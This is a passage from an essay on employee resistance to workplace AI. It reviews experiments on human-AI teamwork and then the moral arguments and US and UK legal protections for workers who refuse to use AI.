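Employees at Procter & Gamble each spent a day in 2024 developing a proposal, alone or in pairs, for a real problem in their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, working together online. Those with AI used a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, after an hour's training in prompting it. Experts scored the proposals' quality from 1 to 10 without knowing which had involved AI. The version in the journal *Organization Science* analyses 791 people, 776 of whom completed all the surveys.

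The table shows how much each group differed, in standard deviations, from people who worked alone without AI. The emotion figures are changes from the start to the end of the task. Positive emotions are enthusiasm, energy and excitement, and negative ones are anxiety, frustration and distress.

| | Quality of proposal | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.14 (not significant) |
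| One person with AI | +0.37 | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | +0.64 | −0.24 |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. People with AI also enjoyed the day more, which may reassure those who expect working with it to be unpleasant. Pairs' negative emotions fell, but this result is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for job level, experience, gender and earlier use of AI.

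The results give less support for having people do the task in teams. Pairs with AI gained 0.18 standard deviations more in positive emotions than individuals with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people without AI, having a human partner added more, 0.27 standard deviations. An employer who wants staff to enjoy trying AI could probably get most of the benefit by letting them use it alone on a problem they care about.

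Participants also rated, before and after the workshop, how much they expected to use AI at work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* tests whether these expectations rose along with positive emotions. Among people who had AI, each extra point of expected use on a five-point scale went with a rise in positive emotions that was 0.68 standard deviations larger. The figure was 0.30 among people who had no AI that day, and both figures are uncertain enough that the difference could be chance. People who have had a good day may be more optimistic about AI whether or not they have just used it.

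People with AI enjoyed the work but were less confident in the result. They were about 9 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to be in the top 10%, although their proposals were better on average. They also seem to have been worse at choosing among their own ideas, picking the best of their five about 37% of the time, compared with about half the time for pairs without AI.

The participants were a favourable audience, since they had signed up for a programme to learn about generative AI and most already had access to ChatGPT at work. Someone like Leila would have been less likely to sign up. Nobody asked the participants whether they thought using AI was wrong. In each pair, one person shared a screen and submitted the proposal, so a reluctant partner could probably have left the AI to the other person.

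Procter & Gamble could still easily supply the missing evidence. It knows who was in each group, so it could compare how much the groups used AI in the following year, as long as it didn't go on to train everyone. The researchers also have a way to tell real use from symbolic adoption, because they counted the sentences in each final proposal that the AI had written almost word for word. Many people took more than three quarters of their text from the AI. A noticeable number kept none of its text and used it only for brainstorming or checking, so a count of zero doesn't prove that somebody was pretending to use it.

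### When AI takes a teammate's place

An experiment with a video game had a much less encouraging result. In *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (Harvard Business Review, 2024), Bruce Kogut describes two-person teams playing *Super Mario Party*, a Nintendo game. Each team had a minute to collect ingredients for a recipe without bumping into a second team on the same screen. After six rounds, an automated player replaced one member of some teams for six more rounds.

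The automated player was better than almost everyone, collecting 7.5 ingredients a round when playing alone, compared with 6.4 for people. Yet in the first round after it replaced a person, teams that included it collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that kept both people. The gap was half as large over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last, so the average loss was about 4% ((8 + 4 × 4 + 0) / 6). All-human teams playing beside a team with an AI also did worse at first.

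The players' opinions did not recover in the same way. Although the AI could help them earn a bigger bonus, 84% preferred their human teammates. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance Challenges and Insights* reports that players distrusted the AI, and that their distrust grew after playing with it. The AGAWA team hopes a game will have the opposite effect.

However, the experiment may exaggerate the problem for office AI. The comparison teams kept their original members, so some of the disruption could have come from losing a familiar partner. Unlike a chatbot, the automated player also couldn't explain what it was about to do. And employees who fear that AI will replace them might respond better to a game in which it joins the team without taking anyone's place.

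Later results are mixed. Qin (2025) found that teams with a simulated AI agent performed much worse than all-human teams. Members of the mixed teams communicated less, and their pupils widened more, a sign of heightened arousal. But they came to see the agent as more helpful and trustworthy over time. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), 2,234 people made advertisements in either human or human-AI teams, and the human-AI teams produced 50% more ads per worker, with better text.

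Qin's teams came to like their AI agent but continued to do poorly with it, whereas the Mario players caught up in performance but still distrusted theirs. An employer therefore can't infer from how well a team works with AI whether the team accepts it, or the reverse.

The Mario and Procter & Gamble results probably differ in large part because of whether people control the pace. A chatbot responds only when asked, and a person can ignore the answer. The automated player moved at the same time as its teammate, who had to predict where it was going. If so, an agent that acts on its own in a team's shared documents is closer to the automated player than to the chatbot.

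Kogut recommends introducing AI to the most skilled workers first, because the weaker players' teams suffered most while the best players' teams gained slightly. At Procter & Gamble, however, AI helped people who rarely worked on new products. On their own, they did 0.32 standard deviations better with AI than without it, while working in a pair without AI gave them almost no advantage (0.02). The insurance company might therefore let a new assessor ask a chatbot questions, but start with experienced staff when trying out an agent that changes shared claim files.

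### What the AI is called and how it plays

Some people might cooperate less with an AI simply because it is an AI. Mutzner and colleagues tested this with a public goods game, in which each player's interest conflicts with the group's. Four players each received 100 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grew by half and was split equally among the four.

If all four players contribute their 100 tokens, each ends the round with 150 (400 × 1.5 / 4). If one player keeps their tokens while the others contribute theirs, that player ends up with 212.5 (100 + 300 × 1.5 / 4) and the others with 112.5. Each token a player contributes returns only 0.375 tokens to them, so a player who cares only about their own payoff contributes nothing.

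Each group contained three people and a computer program. About half of the groups were told that the fourth player was an AI, and the rest were told it was human. The program either gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. Over ten rounds, the 236 participants contributed almost the same amount under either label, with an average difference of 0.4 tokens. The data rule out a difference of more than 5 tokens. The label also had no detectable effect on whether people cooperated in a final one-to-one game.

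The word "AI" alone doesn't seem to make people less cooperative. But players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell whether the AI was generous or selfish. The program's strategy had no significant effect on how much they gave. A game like this is unlikely to upset anyone, but players also can't learn from it what the AI is like to work with. In an office, people can usually see which mistakes the AI made.

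Afterwards, players described the AI as fair, trustworthy and part of the team, though more a tool than a teammate. Those who trusted it more had contributed more, whereas those who were more accepting of AI overall had contributed less. This second result is exploratory, but it is another reason not to assume that people with a favourable attitude to AI will cooperate.

An AI's behaviour matters a great deal when people can see how it plays. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), 94 students played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from their partner. Each student played with another person and with two programs, and learned only after the games which kind of partner they'd had.

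The students then rated each partner on the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, which has 14 statements on, for example, whether the partner was predictable and made its aims clear. On a scale from 1 to 6, the human partner averaged 4.1, a program with rules based on how people play averaged 3.7, and a program that had taught itself by playing with the first program averaged 2.4. The gap between the two programs was about three times as large as the gap between the better program and the human.

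The self-taught program had learned to cooperate with one particular partner, and its habits made little sense to people. An employer planning a game should therefore choose the AI at least as carefully as the game, because a strong player whose moves people can't understand could put them off AI in general.

Attig and colleagues also developed a Teaming Perception Scale, which has nine statements about the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the respondent's own contribution. Across three studies with 409 people, the cooperativity scale was very consistent, with an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.93. The teaming scale was consistent overall, but its three statements about the respondent's own contribution had an alpha of only 0.37 to 0.50 in the card game, which is too low for them to be used separately.

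Scales like these would help an employer find out whether a session felt like teamwork, but they measure people's impression of only one partner in one task.

### Prescribing how a team should use AI

Farach and colleagues, who all work for Microsoft, tested whether a set procedure would improve teamwork with AI. On a training day, 388 Gap employees worked in 194 pairs. Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company. In the morning, pairs used Copilot however they liked. In the afternoon, they had to meet on a video call, talk the plan through, and ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript.

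The procedure seems to have hurt performance. Only 71 of the 97 afternoon pairs produced a plan, compared with 93 of the 97 morning pairs. The afternoon plans also scored lower, averaging 10.7 out of 22 compared with 15.6 for the morning plans.

Some of this gap may not be due to the procedure. People may have been more tired in the afternoon, and the AI model that graded the plans gave longer ones higher scores. The morning plans averaged 740 words and the afternoon ones 454, and accounting for length cuts the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. Of the 165 afternoon participants who described what happened, 77 couldn't follow the procedure because they never managed to meet their partner on a call. The pairs who met and used Copilot together as intended still scored only 12.5, but they weren't randomly selected, so their score is weak evidence about the procedure.

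Before the second task, the morning group had ordinary training in Copilot's features, while the afternoon group learned to treat AI as a "thought partner", rather like a clever intern who needs background information and feedback. Everyone then worked alone, writing a response to concerns about privacy, job losses and energy use at Gap.

Among those who handed in a document, 77% of the afternoon group got full marks, compared with 62% of the morning group. This is mildly encouraging for the training, but there are several problems:

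- The average scores (18.1 and 17.3 out of 20) did not differ significantly. The researchers turned to counting perfect scores after finding that 68% of all documents had one.
- In the afternoon group, 55% handed in nothing, against 37% in the morning group. Depending on who dropped out, the true effect on perfect scores could be anywhere from a 10-point fall to a 31-point rise.
- The researchers did not register their plans in advance, and the training came after the difficult pair task, so its effect is hard to separate from what went before.

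The afternoon group also became more positive about AI during the second task, especially about exploring and experimenting with it. However, the researchers first asked about these beliefs after the pair task, when the afternoon group's were already lower. After they adjusted for that lower starting point, the groups did not differ significantly. The apparent improvement was probably a recovery from a frustrating first task. The training did not clearly persuade people that AI was a thought partner, since that belief rose only slightly more in the afternoon group than in the morning group.

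### When the first shared task goes badly

The less positive beliefs about AI after Gap's pair task are the best available sign that a bad first session can strengthen resistance. The two groups were equally comfortable with AI at the start of the day, but the afternoon group ended up 0.34 standard deviations less positive about it than the morning group, so about 63% of them fell below the morning group's average. The time of day may explain part of the difference, and the afternoon group said they were about as likely as the morning group to use AI in future (4.0 against 4.2 out of 5).

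It isn't clear how long such an effect lasts. Gap's employees seem to have recovered within hours, after a second task that went better, but the Mario players were still distrustful after six rounds. Algorithm aversion suggests that people are slow to forgive an AI's visible mistakes.

Adoption probably depends a lot on whether people return to AI after a bad first experience. The sales staff whom Cao and colleagues studied had to use the algorithm for three weeks, so they couldn't quit after a bad first day. A volunteer can stop after one bad afternoon and never find out that a second try would have been better.

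If a good session raised the chance that an employee uses the assistant the next month by 10 percentage points and a bad one lowered it by 20, sessions would increase average use only if more than two thirds of them went well (20 / (20 + 10)). If 47% of employees, the share of Gap's afternoon participants who couldn't meet their partner, had a bad session, average use would fall by about 4 points (0.53 × 10 − 0.47 × 20). These effects are invented, but they illustrate why an employer should care more about preventing bad sessions than about making good ones more exciting.

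The experiments suggest that the company could test the software beforehand, choose a task that the AI does well, and let each team decide how to use it. It should also hold a second session soon after the first, because the Mario teams needed several rounds to adjust. A short game might be worse than none if it ends while the AI is still hindering the team.

Even a session that goes well is a poor way to find out about moral objections. Leila would have to object in front of her colleagues or go along with the task. If she goes along, the organisers may record her as a success, although she only took part to avoid spoiling the afternoon.

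## Reasons for refusing AI, and what employers owe those who refuse

Leila's complaint about condolence letters is one of several moral objections that workers raise against AI. An employer needs to know how good an objection is before arguing with the worker, overruling her or excusing her.

### What workers say

O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, surveyed 868 scientists who write code for their research, nearly all in the United States. They asked those who had never tried AI for programming, or had given it up, to explain why. Of the 210 written answers, 45 (21%) raised ethical concerns, and the same number said that AI would stop them from becoming competent programmers. Slightly fewer said that they had no need for AI (42), that it didn't save time (41) or that it made mistakes (40).

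The ethical concerns broke down as follows, with some answers raising more than one.

| Concern | Answers |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 25 |
| Conduct of AI companies, including how they train their models | 24 |
| General mistrust of AI | 13 |
| More bad code in circulation | 5 |
| Breach of professional duty | 5 |
| Loss of programming skill among scientists generally | 2 |

Some of these are probably not moral objections. O'Brien and colleagues' example of mistrust is that AI "has serious limitations", which sounds like Joan's objection. Some environmental objections also depend on how much time AI saves. One scientist wrote that the harm "isn't worth the small amount of time they would save me", which implies that a larger saving might be worth it.

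Kemp's figure for ethical opposition among non-users, 43%, is twice the share among these scientists. The groups and the questions both differ. Gallup gave people a list of reasons, and people will agree with a listed reason that they wouldn't have thought to write down. The scientists' answers may be a better guide to what matters most to people, although their sample wasn't random.

Experience seems to affect responses to AI differently in different fields. The scientists with fewer years of programming used AI slightly more often, but among the game developers whom Sikorski, Matulewski and Czerwonka surveyed, the newer professionals liked AI least. Many scientists write code as a means to an end, whereas a junior game artist may see AI as competition for the work they trained to do.

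Most of these moral reasons, and Leila's, fit one of three arguments.

### Complicity

The scientists who wrote about the environment or about AI companies were mostly arguing that a user shares in wrongs that others commit:

1. Companies built generative AI by wrongful means, such as copying people's work without permission, or running it does serious harm.
2. People who use a product support what its maker does.
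3. Supporting a wrong is itself wrong without a good enough reason.
4. Saving time at work is not a good enough reason.

One scientist called the training of AI "basically theft". The courts have been more divided. In June 2025, a US federal judge ruled that the AI company Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books but not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. This supports part of the complaint, but only about one company. Copyright law also doesn't settle whether it is fair to use authors' work to build a product that competes with them.

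Whether the environmental objection to AI holds depends on how someone uses it. Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. An employee who made 50 such requests on each of 230 working days would use about 2.8 kilowatt-hours a year, enough to drive an electric car roughly 15 kilometres.

However, Google's estimate leaves out training, and it covers short exchanges rather than agents that work for hours. If an agent's task took a thousand times as much electricity and the employee ran five a day, the total would be 276 kilowatt-hours a year, around a tenth of what a typical British household uses. So electricity is a weak reason to refuse to use AI for a few drafts a day, but a more serious reason to refuse heavy use of agents.

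The main objection to the complicity argument is that one person's refusal changes nothing. If the insurance company has already paid for Leila's licence, the AI company gets the same money whether or not she logs in. Refusing AI can also seem arbitrary, since almost everyone uses phones and clothes with troubling supply chains.

An objector can reply that people can share in a wrong without making it bigger. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle does something wrong even if the thief would have found another buyer. Refusals can also have an effect together, since an employer may not renew a product that few people use. As for phones, it is reasonable to avoid the wrongs that are easy to avoid and to accept that one can't avoid them all.

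The reply works better against the charge of inconsistency than against that of futility. Using a product isn't much like buying stolen goods if the maker has since paid the people it wronged, so the argument seems strongest for a worker whose own profession supplied the training material without consent.

An employer could test whether an employee objects only to complicity by offering a model whose maker licensed its training data and runs it on clean electricity. If the employee still refused, they would have some other objection as well.

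### Responsibility

Five scientists described using AI as a breach of professional ethics. One wrote that programmers need to know what their code does and that "the best way to do that is to write it myself". In full, the argument is:

1. Professionals must be able to answer for the work they sign.
2. Nobody can answer for work that they don't understand.
3. People don't understand work well enough if AI did it for them.

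Premise 3 is the easiest to attack. In *The right to not use AI at work*, Nugent (2026) discusses a research administrator who refuses AI because he must take responsibility for his own actions. Nugent points out that the administrator could read the AI's output and apply his own judgement to it, and that he may even be doing his job less well by ruling out useful information.

Checking AI's work can be harder than it sounds. In Wiles and colleagues' trial, managers missed most of the errors they were looking for. In a survey by O'Brien and colleagues, scientists who accepted more lines of AI-written code at a time felt more productive. They may have judged their productivity by how much code appeared instead of how much they had verified, but the survey didn't measure code quality, so this is only a suspicion.

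Relying on AI may also weaken the skills needed to check its work. O'Brien and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by researchers at Anthropic, in which programmers who used an AI assistant were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging afterwards, and did not work significantly faster on average. This lends some support to the fear of the 45 scientists who worried about their own learning. That fear is mostly self-interested, but employers should share it, because someone who never learned to write a program will struggle to spot what is wrong with one.

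Premise 2 is too strong. An accountant signs figures from a spreadsheet program without having seen its code, but she needs to understand how reliable the program is and what an error would look like. The same could become true of AI wherever people can test the result, as they can with much software. It is less likely to become true of decisions that somebody must justify to the person affected, such as refusing a claim.

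The responsibility argument therefore supports a rule against signing work one hasn't properly checked. That rule prohibits much careless use of AI, but it prohibits all use only where people come to understand the work by doing it, as trainees do.

### Human presence

Leila's objection is partly about deceit and partly about what one person owes another. The second part goes like this:

1. Some services consist partly of one person's attention to another.
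2. AI can't give that attention, however good its words are.
3. A company that offers such a service owes people the attention as well as the words.

Religious workers may raise a version of this argument. Whittney Barth, who directs a centre for law and religion at Emory University, told the HR association WorldatWork that religious objections may arise at work when AI replaces or represents aspects of human identity.

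A critic could point out that companies sent form letters long before generative AI. If it is acceptable for a clerk to print the same letter 400 times a year, a letter that an AI writes for a single family seems acceptable too. It might well be kinder, and the family might prefer it.

Leila can answer that everyone recognises a form letter, whereas an AI's letter looks as if somebody sat down and thought about the family. But that answer is about deceit, and the company could deal with it by telling families how it writes its letters. Khadpe and colleagues' results on labelled messages suggest that telling them might also take away some of the letter's value.

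That leaves premise 3. An insurer probably owes a bereaved family a correct payment, a clear explanation and someone to ring, but it's doubtful that it also owes them a letter written by a person. A hospice chaplain owes something quite different. The argument is strong for some occupations and weak for others, which fits the repugnance scores that Friis and Riley collected.

Concern for the families can also be a reason to use AI. If the assistant wrote the routine part of each letter and Leila used the time saved to telephone families, they would get more of her attention. But she might reasonably doubt that the company would let her use the time that way.

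Each argument covers different tasks, so accepting one would oblige an employer to excuse different amounts of work.

| Argument | What it covers | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Complicity | Every task done with that product | A supplier with licensed training data and lower emissions |
| Responsibility | Work that someone signs or must justify | Time to check, and training without AI for beginners |
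| Human presence | Services in which personal attention matters | Telling the recipients, and letting them choose a person |

### Two American exemptions

Employers can have a legal duty to accommodate an objection even if they find it unconvincing. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to accommodate workers' religious practices unless this would cause undue hardship. Accommodating workers means changing their duties so that they don't have to act against a sincere belief.

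Two workers are known to have obtained religious exemptions from using AI at work in 2026. *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina and a Unitarian Universalist, received hers in May after raising religious, environmental and ethical objections.

David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky whose job includes editing grant applications, followed in September. He has been a Humanist for about 30 years. Humanism is a belief system without a god that centres on human well-being and responsibility for one's own choices. In *As bosses push workers to use AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Durman said that handing over any decision-making reduces people's ability to act towards Humanist goals. He also cited lost jobs, environmental damage and the "theft of human creativity", combining the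 argument about responsibility with one about complicity.

The university had not required Durman to use AI, but colleagues and managers had suggested it more and more often, and he wanted an exemption before using it became compulsory. He wrote to the university in late August with help from the American Humanist Association, met its equal opportunity office in mid-September, and received an answer on 25 September. He does not have to use AI himself, but the university may still expect him to attend meetings that involve it, work with colleagues who use it, and submit documents through websites that use it. The university may also review the arrangement as his job and the technology change.

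Neither case sets a precedent because, as Nugent notes, both employers agreed. No court had to decide whether the beliefs qualified or how much hardship an employer must bear.

### How far the duty goes in the US

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, extends the law's protection beyond church membership to some moral and ethical beliefs held as sincerely as religious ones. According to the law firm FordHarrison, the belief needn't be conventional or shared by others. An employer with an objective reason for doubt may make a limited inquiry into whether the belief is religious and sincere, but should avoid judging whether it is true.

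The EEOC doesn't extend this to personal preferences or to political and economic views. Sorting requests will be difficult because the reasons are often mixed. The law firm Seyfarth notes that a request may combine religious and secular reasons, and that one based on a factual mistake about AI may involve no real conflict with a belief. Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical on AI will probably prompt some requests from Catholics, though it doesn't tell them to reject AI. *Assessing Employee Legal Protections* (2025), a law article, also raises the question of what an employer should do about an employee who believes that AI is divine.

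Refusing to accommodate a worker's objection without good reason can be expensive for an employer. The National Law Review describes an evangelical Christian who believed that his employer's hand scanner would imprint him with the "Mark of the Beast". The employer had let workers with injured hands use a keypad but wouldn't let him. He won a verdict of nearly $600,000, which an appeal court upheld.

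The duty ends where it would cause the employer undue hardship. Many courts used to count anything more than a minimal cost as undue hardship. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a case about a postal worker who wouldn't work on Sundays, the Supreme Court said that an employer must show substantial increased costs in relation to its particular business. The size, nature and operating costs of the business all matter.

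If Leila writes five condolence letters a week and each takes her 40 minutes longer without the assistant, that adds about 153 hours over 46 weeks, or $4,600 at $30 an hour. A large insurer would have difficulty arguing that this cost is substantial, but a brokerage with three employees might be able to. The law firm Stinson mentions safety risks, measurable losses of productivity and effects on co-workers as possible evidence of hardship.

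Federal appeals courts are still working out how to apply *Groff*, and lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* expect engineers to be harder to accommodate than people who use AI only for minor tasks. They also warn that an accommodation that is reasonable this year may not be next year. Maus's case is striking because software engineering is among the jobs that AI has changed most.

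It is uncertain whether Leila would qualify. Her objection is moral and sincere, but it concerns one kind of letter and isn't part of a wider creed. A Humanist colleague who gave the same reasons would probably have a better claim. This distinction may be sensible in law, since judges need some limit, but it is a poor way for an employer to decide whose reasons deserve consideration.

### When UK law protects a belief

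UK law starts from a ban on discrimination instead of a duty to accommodate. Section 10 of the Equality Act 2010 covers any religious or philosophical belief, or the lack of one. In the leading case on philosophical beliefs, *Grainger plc v Nicholson* (2009), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a belief in climate change could qualify. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Grainger case* (2010) noted that the decision left open questions about how beliefs relate to scientific evidence.

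The tribunal set out five tests. The belief must:

- be genuine;
- be a belief, and not an opinion or viewpoint based on the information available at present;
- concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour;
- have a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance;
- deserve respect in a democracy, fit with human dignity and not clash with other people's fundamental rights.

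Requiring a belief rather than an opinion sorts objections in much the same way as asking whether someone would still object to a better AI. In an earlier case, a magistrate didn't want to place children with same-sex couples because he found the evidence for it unconvincing. He lost because he had an opinion about the evidence and no objection in principle. Joan's view of the assistant would fail for the same reason. An objection that doesn't depend on consequences has a better chance, although a belief based on science can also qualify.

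Leila's difficulty would be showing that her belief is cogent and important enough to be protected. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Dr David Mackereth v The Department for Work and Pensions & Anor* (2022), the judges observed that the more narrowly someone defines a belief, the less likely it is to count as philosophical. The belief that "people should not pretend to a care that nobody has taken" might therefore qualify, while "AI should not write condolence letters" would not. The judges also said that the tests are modest and shouldn't deprive minority beliefs of protection.

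Piotr would almost certainly fail. Legal Futures' *Fear of catching Covid “not a protected belief”, tribunal rules* describes a woman who stayed away from work in 2020 because she feared infection. The tribunal decided that a fear is not a belief. A general appeal to freedom does not seem to help either. Edge (2025), a barrister, describes a worker who refused to wear a face mask and relied on a belief in freedom, dignity and bodily autonomy. The tribunal found no protected belief, and the appeal judge upheld its decision.

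A protected belief doesn't protect everything a person does because of it. In June 2026, the appeal tribunal overturned a ruling in favour of an ambulance worker who denied that systemic racism exists. He had linked his denial to a belief that everyone should be treated equally, but the tribunal rejected the link, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *No protection for belief that all people should be treated equally* (2026). The law firm Birketts concludes from the case that the connection between belief and conduct must be clear and direct.

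Environmental objectors would have to show that refusing AI follows from their belief in climate change, which could be difficult. The belief itself would probably qualify for protection under *Grainger*, but many people who share it use AI, and an employer could point out how little electricity a short request takes.

If a belief and the refusal both qualify for legal protection, the employer can still defend a rule that everyone must use AI. The CIPD, the professional body for HR, says such a rule is indirect discrimination only if it disadvantages people because of their belief and the employer can't objectively justify it. Mackereth, a doctor who wouldn't use transgender patients' preferred pronouns, lost partly on this point. The tribunal accepted that the policy was necessary and proportionate to protect potentially vulnerable people, and that his employers had looked for a workaround.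 An insurer that required AI only to produce letters faster would have a less important aim.

According to the HR company Cintra, no employment tribunal has yet ruled on opposition to AI. Cintra's *The AI Conscientious Objector* describes a client whose employee refused to attend a basic AI awareness session. In it, Sarah Gray argues that attending training doesn't mean endorsing its subject, and that employees must generally follow reasonable instructions. That is fair, but the session would have involved drafting a letter with AI, which goes beyond learning about it. The employer could have let the employee attend and review someone else's draft.

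### The employer's side

Employers have good reasons to resist a general right to refuse AI. Employees agree to follow reasonable instructions, and the company normally chooses the tools. A clerk in 1995 could not have insisted on keeping a typewriter. Leila can reply that she agreed to write letters, not to deceive the people who receive them. Her reply works only if the letters are deceptive, so the company would do better to address whether they are than to cite her contract.

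Fairness to colleagues is a stronger point. Suppose ten people write the company's letters, and a letter takes 60 minutes by hand and 20 with the assistant. If all ten use it, they finish 30 letters an hour. If Leila doesn't, the team finishes 28, so everyone works about 7% longer to send the same number. If five people refuse, the team finishes 20 and everyone works 50% longer. The burden on the team therefore grows from small to serious as more people are exempted.

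Colleagues may also have opposing principles. Nugent imagines two Humanists, one who thinks it immoral to use AI because it undermines human autonomy, and one who thinks it immoral not to use AI where it makes people more productive. An employer can let both act on their beliefs when they work separately, but one of them has to give way when they share a task.

Competition is also a reason not to exempt many people from central tasks. A company whose rivals write letters three times as fast may eventually have to cut prices or staff, and an objector's colleagues would bear some of the losses. But this hardly applies when the exemption covers one research administrator or a few letters a week.

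An exemption can also benefit the employer. Someone who still does the work unaided keeps the skill needed to check the AI, can carry on if the system fails, and gives the company something to compare the assistant with. For example, the company could see whether families complain less about Leila's letters than about the assistant's.

### Whether it is right to reduce resistance

Much of the research on resistance treats it as something to remove. That seems harmless in Piotr's case, because he has no argument against the assistant and would probably be glad to lose his unease, as long as nobody forces a remedy on him.

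A useful question about any method of changing Leila's mind is whether it would work just as well if she were right. An enjoyable afternoon with a friendly AI might soften her view even if the letters do deceive families, so her change of heart would be no evidence that she had been mistaken. By contrast, asking bereaved families whether they mind would persuade her only if they didn't.

A company can justifiably use a pleasant session to introduce AI, as long as it says what the session is for. People form most of their attitudes through habit and the people around them, and nobody thinks a friendly induction day is manipulative. Fear can also distort judgement, so making employees comfortable may help them think. But the company isn't justified in treating the session as a reply to an employee's argument against using AI.

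Employers can do four things about an objector, and all of them have drawbacks.

- **Persuasion** takes the objector's reasons seriously, as long as the company might change its own mind. It takes time, and some people will not be persuaded.
- **Required use** can correct a mistaken belief about performance, as Cao and colleagues' trial with sales staff suggests. A short trial on low-stakes work would be a fair thing to ask of Joan. For Leila it would mean doing what she thinks is wrong, and she might only pretend.
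- **Exemption** spares the objector, at a cost to colleagues that grows with the number of people excused. Some people may claim a principle to avoid learning something new, and those who are sincere may suffer for it at their next appraisal.
- **A say in how AI is introduced** lets objectors influence the practice itself. Staff could help to decide which letters the assistant drafts and what the company tells families. Stinson notes that AI can be a subject of union bargaining. A majority may still outvote the objectors, and some managers will consult people only for show.

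Exempting an employee does not always resolve the objection. If Leila is right, excusing her protects her conscience but does nothing for the families her argument was about, because Colin will send them an AI's letter instead. Someone who objects to a wrong done to other people therefore has a particular claim to be heard on the policy. Durman, by contrast, said he wasn't trying to affect other people's work.

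An employer seems to owe every sincere objector an answer, whether or not a creed or an association backs the request, and this is more than the law requires. If the person still objects after hearing the answer, and excusing them from the task would be only a modest burden, as with Leila's letters, it is reasonable to excuse them. The employer doesn't owe them freedom from all contact with AI, or a guarantee that the job will stay the same.

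If the company later moved all its correspondence to an AI agent, Leila might have no letters left to write. Keeping her on to do nothing would be unfair to her coworkers. But she would have a reasonable claim to plenty of notice and a real chance at other work, such as answering the phone when families call.
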